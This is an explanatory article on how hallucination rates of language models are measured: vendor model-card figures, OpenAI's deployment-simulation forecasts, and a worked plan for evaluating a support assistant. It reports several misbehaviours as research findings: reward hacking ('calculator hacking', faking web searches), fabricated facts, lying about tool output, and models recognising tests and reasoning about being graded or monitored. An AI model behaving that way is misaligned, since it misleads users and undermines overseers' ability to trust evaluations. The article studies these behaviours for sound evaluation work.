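Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, divides the subject differently. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results, reports that 12.1% of the model's responses on a multilingual test of factual knowledge were incorrect and 55.2% were "Unsure". If the rest were correct, the model was wrong about 27% of the time when it gave an answer. On another test, it rejected false premises 80.0% of the time. Anthropic had made that test harder, so this figure isn't comparable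 even with those in its own earlier cards.

The summary also covers MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert things it otherwise treats as false. A model that repeats a mistake from its training data and treats it as true could pass MASK and still hallucinate. Anthropic still covers honesty in its reports, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it under alignment in the November card.

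Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable's extra safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the two versions could have different abstention rates on questions in those fields.

Google's researchers have developed their own tests, including SimpleQA Verified and FACTS. Closed-book results on these tests are scores for correct answers, so higher is better. Subtracting such a score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because the remainder includes abstentions.

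One company reports errors in conversations chosen because of past failures, another reports wrong answers to short multilingual questions, and the third reports right answers to obscure questions. A buyer can't convert one figure into another, because each company tests different questions and mostly reports results for its own models.

### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons within one test and one family of models are safer, particularly if the gap appears in every field. On HalluHard without search, Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated more often than Sonnet 4.5 in all four fields, and Sonnet 4.5 more often than Opus 4.5. One developer made all three models and the same grader scored them, so differences in style or the grader's preferences are less likely to explain the order.

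Two models from different companies are easiest to compare when one gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones to the same questions. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro does better than GPT-5 in both respects, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for an error.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave fewer right answers than GPT-5 but also fewer wrong ones, so their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5 scores higher when the penalty is below about 0.86 points, and Opus scores higher when it is above that.

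## Estimating the rate from real conversations

A company whose product already has users can estimate the product's hallucination rate without a benchmark by grading replies from real conversations. The estimate depends on how the company chooses those conversations.

| Sample | How the developer gets it | What the error rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Representative traffic | Draws past conversations at random | Ordinary use, if future users resemble past ones |
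| Flagged conversations | Collects those in which users reported an error | Requests that an earlier model got wrong |
| Live monitoring | Grades a random sample of new replies after release | What users are getting now |

Live monitoring gives the closest estimate of the deployed rate because it uses real inputs and the real serving stack, but the results arrive only after people have read the errors. Past traffic is available before release, but it contains the old model's replies, so the developer has to generate new ones with the new model.

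User flags are the easiest data to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose 400 of 10,000 replies contain a factual error. Users report 20 of them, along with 10 correct replies they disagree with. The flag rate is then 0.3%, while the error rate is 4%. The flagged errors also aren't typical of the 400, because users are more likely to notice a wrong date for their own town's festival than a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

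### What flagged conversations can measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports results on the same kind of user-flagged conversations that OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. OpenAI describes the conversations as especially prone to hallucination and "not a representative slice of all production traffic".

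The test is reasonable evidence that Sol improved on requests of this kind. It doesn't give the error rate in ordinary use, because the flagged set doesn't show how common such requests are or how Sol does on the rest. It also can't detect new mistakes on requests that the old models handled well, since those conversations aren't in the set. If errors on flagged conversations fell from 40% to 30%, the ordinary rate could have fallen too, or it could have stayed the same because Sol made new errors on other requests.

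The size of an improvement can depend on the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, compares new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. One set represents ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, one contains flagged failures, and one contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol cut factual errors by roughly 60% on all three. Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. A developer who looked only at the first of those results would think the two models had improved about equally.

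OpenAI warns that none of the three sets gives the hallucination rate in production. The first comes closest, but it represents only fact-heavy conversations, so it leaves out most editing, brainstorming and small talk.

The same card has an example, about self-harm rather than hallucination, in which a hard test and live use gave different results. Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on simulated conversations that OpenAI designed to be adversarial, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in online experiments.

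Later cards kept this kind of test. In September, OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvements at very low reasoning settings. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also covers performance in flagged cases in its hallucination section.

It is easy to repeat such figures without their caveats. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The only test in the hallucination section of Astra's card uses flagged conversations, so if those figures come from there, they describe hard cases rather than what a typical user would see. According to Fortune, OpenAI also noted in its announcement of Astra that evaluation scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort, so they may not apply to the default setting.

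### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI published a five-step method for making a forecast from representative traffic before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes it, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which is called the prefix, and deletes everything after it.
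2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the product's as the developer can make them.
3. An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions labels each reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

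The prefix includes the earlier conversation, which a single-turn benchmark lacks, so the new model can interpret a message like "10 more". If the old model made a false statement there, the new model may build on it or correct it.

But those earlier replies still come from the old model, and a new model might have avoided the mistake or led the user to ask something else. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a new error would affect the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

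The test of the method used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tools, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-5 was the starting point, so there were 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three later models.

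The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved their software and registered new ones on April 20, 2026, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so both sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers measure a forecast's error as a ratio, with the larger rate on top:

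error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

The median error across the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For example, if the actual rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast of either 15 or 6.67 is off by this factor.

The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because the categories range from about one case per 100,000 replies to several hundred, so any method that can tell common from rare misbehavior will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

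Predicting change is a harder test of the method. Williams and colleagues compared its predictions with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism. Across the three releases, rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts.

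Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were ties. In all three releases, the old and new models both had zero extremism failures on these prompts, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. When small changes are included, the simulation's predictions were right in 20 of 27 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 16.

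This result still matters for hallucination because OpenAI's flagged conversations, like the difficult prompts, consist of real requests on which earlier models failed. If results on the difficult prompts often fail to show the direction of change in ordinary use, results on the flagged conversations might too, although nobody has published the same comparison for factual errors.

The simulation didn't beat the simplest forecast overall. To compare it with assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model, the researchers used a score that gets worse as a forecast makes the observed count less probable. If a category occurs K times in N replies and the forecast probability is p, the score is

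−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better (lower) in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. A developer can't use the simulation only for the categories whose rates will change that much, because nobody knows before release which ones they are.

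### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched the web. The result may be right, but the model didn't look anything up. OpenAI traces the behavior to GPT-5.1 and classes it as reward hacking, which means getting credit in training through a shortcut the developers didn't intend.

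The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding something new. The automated search found the behavior when the researchers ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before users did. No benchmark of factual questions would have revealed it, because the fault lies in how the model used a tool, not in the answer. However, this is weak evidence that the search would find other behaviors, because it is a single, fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about.

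### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversation prefixes from its own deployment.

| GPT-5.4's replies | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Simulated, on prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment | 10 |
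| Simulated, on prefixes from GPT-5.4's deployment | 15 |
| Real | 30 |

The first two rows differ only in the prefixes, which account for a factor of 1.5 in the error. The last two rows use the same kind of conversations, so the environment accounts for the remaining factor of 2. Together, the two errors make the forecast wrong by a factor of 3. If they went in opposite directions, they would partly cancel, and the forecast could look accurate despite both.

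In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed that software. The simulation and the product used the same weights, so this is further evidence of how much the serving stack can change a model's behavior.

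Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search in March may return different pages from the same search in January, and an unreleased model can't safely edit a user's live files. For a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell the difference.

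That is encouraging for coding tools, but it doesn't show that hallucination rates would match. A simulated search result can look realistic and still lack the sentence that would have prevented an error.

The mix of conversations also shifts while a model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. System prompt changes during those weeks may explain part of this. The researchers suggest sampling from the most recent weeks, although they used a longer period themselves.

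### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

Three of the 20 categories overlap with hallucination, though none is specifically for factual errors. The table gives the rates of these three per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't | 268 | 127 | 322 |
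| Concealed uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | Misreported tool output or invented results | 65 | 198 | 207 |

The simulation's forecast was very accurate for lying about tools, where it predicted that the rate would triple. For the other two, it was less accurate than assuming the previous rate would stay the same. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's, but the rate rose.

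Fabricated facts also determined the result of the overall comparison. Errors on common behaviors count more in the score, so being off by a factor of 2.5 in this category worsened the simulation's score more than being off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking. The simulation's average would have been slightly better than the simple forecast's if fabricated facts were excluded, but much worse if lying about tools were excluded instead. A copying error in the original registered figures put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was.

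This category is much narrower than the usual meaning of hallucination, since it includes only replies where the model's reasoning shows that it doesn't believe what it tells the user. A wrong treaty date that the model believes is correct doesn't count. The 322 cases per 100,000 amount to about 0.3% of replies, whereas OpenAI's earlier tests on realistic prompts found a major factual error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. The models and prompts differ, but most ordinary factual errors probably fall outside the category.

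Estimates from real conversations are also limited by the grader. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plays down an increase in fabricated facts, partly because the grader for this category has lower precision, meaning that more of the replies it flags are false alarms. The card doesn't give the grader's precision. When a behavior is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most of a grader's flags wrong. For example, if a grader flags 322 of 100,000 replies and wrongly flags 0.2% of the sound ones, about 200 of the 322 flags are false.

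Checking the forecast after release doesn't solve this, because the same grader labels both sets of replies. If it makes the same mistakes on both, the forecast and the rate measured after release can agree closely and both be wrong. A developer would need to have people check some of the labels, then correct the rate for the grader's errors.

The GPT-5.6 card also forecasts that Sol would conceal uncertainty roughly 10% less often than GPT-5.5, and it reports no calculator hacking in the simulated replies. To reduce the effect of flaws in the simulation, OpenAI compared a simulated Sol with a simulated GPT-5.5 instead of with real traffic. It used a 10% significance threshold and didn't adjust for making several comparisons, so about one comparison in ten would look significant even if nothing had changed.

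OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it had since changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check them against the real rates, which is the final step of the method. The Astra card lists a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding traffic in its contents but none of ChatGPT traffic, so OpenAI didn't update the ChatGPT forecast for concealed uncertainty in that card.

These limits come from OpenAI's choice of categories. OpenAI notes that the method could estimate how often a model does anything that a grader can label, which would include making false factual claims. Sample size would be less of a problem than it is for rare misbehavior. OpenAI's simulations can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, but if 5% of replies contain a hallucination, a random sample of 2,000 would give a standard error of about half a percentage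 point. Most of the effort would go into checking the facts in those replies.

### Models that recognize tests

Another advantage of real conversations over benchmarks is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognizes a test might answer more cautiously than usual, or guess more because it expects a score. To check how recognizable several kinds of tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate replies in each setting, then asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation was real use or a test. They also measured how often the model's own reasoning mentioned how someone might grade or monitor it.

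| Source of the conversations | Detector labeled as a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question-answering test | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |

In every group of traditional tests, including private ones, the detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on real traffic largely came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

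None of these tests measures hallucination, but SimpleQA's questions also have an exam-like format, so a model could probably recognize them as a test. That recognition may not change the score. On AIME and OpenAI-Proof QA, the model seldom reasoned about grading or monitoring, even though the detector identified them as tests almost every time. The model reasoned about grading or monitoring much more often on scheming tests, which suggests that recognition is a bigger problem for tests of honesty or obedience than for plain factual questions. Counting such reasoning would miss any effect that the model didn't put into words.

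Newer models may also be better at recognizing a simulation. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, it found signs in the models' reasoning that they suspected a test in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's sessions and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The models may have recognized the test from the simulated tools. A judge comparing simulated Astra sessions with the originals mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

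### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has a product's private conversations, so an independent tester needs a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from volunteers. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of its conversations, then compared the results with real ChatGPT rates.

Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. For most categories, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of three of the actual rate. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. They can therefore suggest which problems are common, but they aren't accurate enough to choose between two similar models.

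Outsiders are also handicapped because they usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Fabricated facts would be especially hard to label without the reasoning, since the definition depends on what the model wrote there. A tester who checked claims against outside sources would avoid this problem.

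WildChat's conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and were held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They include little of the searching and tool use that people now expect. Because the users were talking to OpenAI's models, the conversations may also predict hallucination rates better for those models than for other companies' models. But anyone can run several companies' models on the same WildChat prefixes with the same grader, which is seldom possible with private logs.

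### Traffic that the forecasts leave out

For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and all conversations from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software couldn't process them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also excluded conversations with images or other media.

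Those exclusions cover most applications that other companies build. A support chatbot or a legal research tool usually reaches the model through the API, with its own system prompt and documents. An employee who asks about a contract typically attaches it or uses a business account. Even a perfect forecast for the remaining ChatGPT traffic would omit the requests that matter most to these companies.

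The study also covers only reasoning models, not the faster models that ChatGPT uses for quick replies. A deployer can't use OpenAI's rates as estimates for its own application, but it can apply OpenAI's method to its own logs.

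## How to build an evaluation for a particular application

Suppose a company that sells dishwashers and washing machines runs a support assistant on its website. A customer types a question, a search tool retrieves passages from the company's manuals, warranty terms and parts list, and a language model uses those passages to write a reply. The company wants to know how often the replies contain false statements, and whether a planned switch to another language model will make them more or less reliable.

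This company is invented, but real companies have similar tools. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an outside test of a Singapore Airlines assistant that also retrieves documents before it answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues that testers should pay more attention to whole applications, because most work so far has focused on the models inside them.

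### Deciding which errors count

The company first has to write down what an error is and how much each kind matters.

| Severity | Example |
|---|---|
| Dangerous | Tells a customer to open the back panel without unplugging the machine |
| Serious | Gives the warranty as five years when it is two |
| Minor | Gives the wrong page of the manual |

The company also needs a rule for true statements that its documents don't contain, such as a tip about removing limescale with vinegar. If a manual is wrong and the assistant repeats it, the customer gets bad advice, but the company should fix the manual, not the assistant. It can count such cases separately.

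Support engineers should help write these rules. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, describe involving a doctor too late. They used automatic hallucination measures to score the doctor's answers to medical questions alongside answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The doctor scored worse, mainly because the doctor's answers were much denser in factual claims. The answers also cited no sources, and when the researchers pressed the doctor for one, the reply was "med school". An engineer who tells a customer to clean the filter may not cite the manual either, so a measure that rewards citations could penalize good advice.

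There is no standard pass mark. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, leaves each organization to set its own. The company should set one for each level of severity before it sees any results.

### Choosing the inputs

The company draws customer messages at random from the past month's logs, along with the conversation before each one. It keeps spelling mistakes and repeated questions, since customers send both.

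A random sample may contain too few of the riskiest requests. If 3% of messages are about leaks, burning smells or electric shocks, a sample of 730 will include only about 22. The company could test 150 such messages instead, then weight the results so that these messages still count for 3% of the overall rate.

The frequently asked questions on the company's website would be easier to use, but staff wrote them to fit the documents. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and only 17% used any random sampling. Their example is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger ones.

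### Running the whole assistant

The test should use the same search tool, system prompt, filters and host as the live assistant, and the testers should record these settings. The assistant then writes a new reply to each stored message, as in deployment simulation.

The customer's next message in the log responds to the old reply, so it may not fit the new one. For perhaps 200 of the conversations, a person or a second model can play the customer and write two follow-up questions for each. Staff should compare these with real follow-ups in the logs.

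The company should also make retrieval fail on purpose, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The support team could switch off the search tool, delete the page that holds the answer, or replace the current warranty terms with last year's. In the first two cases, the assistant should say that it can't find the answer. The company should report the results of these staged failures separately from the overall rate, because the random sample already includes questions on which search ordinarily fails.

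IMDA recommends testing the parts of an application as well as its final output, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, the assistant might retrieve the manual for the wrong machine and still give the right advice because both machines use the same filter. The same error could lead to wrong advice for a customer whose machines use different filters.

### Extracting and checking claims

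Suppose the assistant writes, "The warranty covers your door seal for two years, and a new seal costs €35." This contains at least three claims: the warranty covers the seal, the coverage lasts two years, and a new seal costs €35. A grader model can list the claims and check each one. To grade long answers from GPT-5, OpenAI had its o3 model list the relevant claims, then check them online in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure. The support company should send the "unsure" claims to a person, because leaving them out could make the assistant look more accurate than it is.

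The grader needs the company documents that were in force at the time of the test, including ones the assistant didn't retrieve. Web pages are the wrong evidence for this application because another site might describe the warranty for a different country. Checking each claim against the retrieved text as well helps locate the source of an error.

| Retrieved passages support the claim | Correct document supports the claim | Likely explanation |
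|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No error |
| Yes | No | Search found the wrong page or an old one |
| No | No | The model misread the passages or made something up |
| No | Yes | The model relied on memory or guessed correctly |

People find this work difficult too. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to check answers against retrieved documents for a benchmark called TRIVIA+. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. For the first part of the dataset, two people labelled each answer. If they disagreed, the researchers added two more annotators, then another two if necessary. The support company could do the same and let a senior engineer settle the remaining disagreements.

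### How many replies to check

Suppose the company expects about 5% of claims to be wrong and wants a 95% confidence interval that extends one percentage point either way. If claims were independent and the grader made no mistakes, it would need

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 claims

Claims in the same reply are not independent, as in HalluHard's conversations. If each reply contains k claims and the correlation between them is r, the company has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × r. With seven claims per reply and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.8, so the company needs about 5,100 claims, or 730 replies.

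A pilot test can give a better estimate of the correlation. If the correlation is 0.1, about 420 replies would be enough. Accepting a margin of two points instead of one cuts the sample to a quarter, or about 180 replies at the original correlation.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. Samples of that size can reveal common faults, but they can't measure a low error rate precisely. If 50 randomly chosen replies contain no errors, the true share of replies with errors could still be almost 6%. Even if 730 replies contain no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be about 0.4%, or four in every thousand customers who get a reply.

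### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss wrong claims and flag sound ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims it passes. Suppose these are 0.85 and 0.95 for the support company's grader, and 5% of the assistant's claims are wrong. The grader flags 85% of the wrong claims, which is 4.25% of all claims, and 5% of the sound ones, which is another 4.75%. The measured error rate is therefore 9%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

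The company can work backwards from the reported rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and derives confidence intervals for the corrected rate.

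The correction makes the estimate less precise. Even if the company knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, it would need about 4,900 independent claims, rather than 1,825, for a margin of error of one percentage point. In practice it has to estimate both from claims that people have checked, and a small error in either can noticeably change the corrected rate. If the specificity is really 0.94, the same 9% corresponds to a true rate of 3.8%.

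#### Why agreement is a poor measure of a grader

Developers often report how frequently a grader agrees with people. In GPT-5's tests on realistic prompts, the grader agreed with people 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, so some of the remaining 25% was human error. But OpenAI doesn't give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the agreement rate isn't enough to calculate them. If both were 0.75, the formula would turn an observed rate of 9% into an impossible −32%.

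A grader can also agree with human checkers most of the time without catching any errors. When 5% of claims are wrong, a grader that passes every claim agrees with a perfect human checker 95% of the time. The support company's grader, which catches most errors, agrees 94.5% of the time.

On TRIVIA+, a judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, but the published figures imply a specificity of only about 71%. If 5% of an application's answers were wrong, this judge would flag about 32% of all answers, and most of those flagged would be correct. It also did worse when the source documents were longer than 5,000 characters. Newer graders are probably better, but the support company should still test its grader on its own manuals, which are long.

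A second model is no substitute for human checkers. Chen and colleagues found that one detector was 93% accurate when scored against labels from a model judge, but only 74% accurate against human labels.

#### Combining human and automatic labels

Suppose the grader checks all the claims in 730 replies, and people check 600 of those claims, each from a different reply. The company could use the 600 human labels in several ways. The margins below are for a 95% confidence interval.

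| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Use only the 600 human labels | ±1.7 points |
| Estimate sensitivity and specificity, then apply the formula | ±2.6 points |
| Add the average difference between human and automatic labels to the automatic rate | ±2.1 points |
| Have people check flagged and passed claims separately | ±1.1 points |

The formula gives a less precise result than ignoring the grader altogether, because any error in the estimated specificity affects the 95% of claims that are sound. The results of Lee and colleagues show that even with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the formula beats human labels alone only when the true error rate is above about 6%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, which collects people's preferences between chatbot replies, and none was good enough to make the formula the better choice. On an easier benchmark, a grader based on GPT-4.1-mini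 was good enough.

The third method is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with many predicted ones. The fourth works best here because it concentrates human effort on the claims most likely to be wrong. People might check 210 flagged claims and 390 passed ones. If 47% of the flagged claims and 0.8% of the passed ones are wrong, the overall rate is 0.09 × 47% + 0.91 × 0.8%, or about 5%. The ±1.1 is approximate because the 390 passed claims would contain only about three errors.

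This method needs new human labels whenever the error rate changes. Suppose a better model gets 2.5% of its claims wrong, and the grader flags 7% of all its claims. Reusing the old percentages would give an estimate of 4.1%. The formula would give the correct 2.5%, provided the grader is as accurate on the new model's replies as it was on the old model's.

That may not be true if the new model writes differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and not to assume they are the same for every model. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small leftover bias can make the worse one look better. The support company should therefore have people check a new sample for each model.

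### Reporting errors, abstentions and usefulness

The company should report abstentions and useful answers alongside errors. Separating the questions its documents can answer from those they can't also helps. Here are invented results for 730 questions under the assistant's current instructions and under more cautious ones.

| Outcome | Current instructions | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer: full reply without errors | 520 | 470 |
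| Documents contain the answer: reply with an error | 80 | 50 |
| Documents contain the answer: assistant declines | 30 | 110 |
| Documents lack the answer: reply with an error | 40 | 15 |
| Documents lack the answer: assistant declines | 60 | 85 |

The cautious instructions cut the response-level rate from 16% to 9%, or 55 fewer replies with errors. They also send 80 more customers to a human agent with questions the assistant could have tried to answer. The change is worthwhile if the average reply with an error costs the company more than about one and a half unnecessary handovers. The company should do this calculation separately for dangerous errors, because they cost far more than a wrong page number.

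The company should run the evaluation again whenever it changes the model, host, system prompt or search tool, or makes a major change to its documents. Running the old and new versions on the same messages gives the most precise comparison, and adding recent messages keeps the test up to date. The company should hide some of the messages from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the assistant until it does well on those questions. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models to the scoring system, more than all the other entrants combined.

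### How far the published guidance helps

Norman and colleagues argue that hallucination benchmarks should be repeatable, open to everyone and built with experts in each field. The doctor's story is a good argument for involving experts early, but it comes from a study with only 64 questions and one physician, and it tested an old model. Openness is harder for the support company, because its test contains customers' messages and developers may accidentally train on public test questions. The company can publish its method and keep the questions private.

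The criteria behind TRIVIA+ are for benchmarks that test hallucination detectors. Chen and colleagues want such benchmarks to have:

- errors that models made naturally
- labels checked by people
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

The support company can use most of this list to test its grader, but it doesn't need several subject areas, and it needs training labels only if it trains its own detector. The most important item on the list is natural errors. One detector scored 0.996 out of 1 on a benchmark whose errors a model had written on request, but no more than about 0.67 on benchmarks with natural errors. A company that tests its grader by adding wrong prices to good replies could become far too confident in it.

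The eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues are the most useful for planning. They include defining what the test measures, sampling representative tasks, analyzing errors and reporting uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The recommendations are expert judgments based on reading papers about benchmarks, and the review didn't test whether benchmarks that follow them better predict performance in real use.

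Government guidance covers only part of the problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft of practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, intended for developers, deployers and outside testers. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation goal but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

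In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the European Union, built on that draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises testers to match the conditions of real use and to check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push testers towards whatever is easy for a machine to score. But it doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation, interpret the results, or test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the support company needs help with all three. A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to the company's needs. It proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals.

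### Objections

If a specialist needs five minutes per claim, checking 5,100 claims takes about 425 hours. Checking 600 takes 50 hours and, with a reasonably good grader, gives almost the same precision. A small company could accept a wider margin of error or focus on the dangerous and serious errors. Norman and colleagues point out that expert answers remain useful for testing later models, so the cost is spread over several years. Answers for a support assistant go out of date sooner because prices and warranty terms change.

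**Privacy.** Customers didn't write their messages for testers to read. The company can run the evaluation on its own systems, limit who sees the messages, and remove names and addresses. It should replace some details with realistic substitutes instead of deleting them. Without a purchase date, for example, the assistant can't work out whether a warranty has expired, so the test question becomes harder than the real one. If the company uses only conversations from customers who consent, the sample may differ from its actual traffic.

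A new assistant has no logs before launch, but the company probably has emails and call records from its support desk. IMDA also suggests trials with early users, simulated users, and artificial test questions based on a small set of real ones. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a more elaborate NIST pilot that included field testing, annotation of the resulting dialogues, and questionnaires for the testers. People write differently to a chatbot than to a support desk, so the first estimate is provisional, and the company should repeat the evaluation on real conversations within a few weeks of launch.

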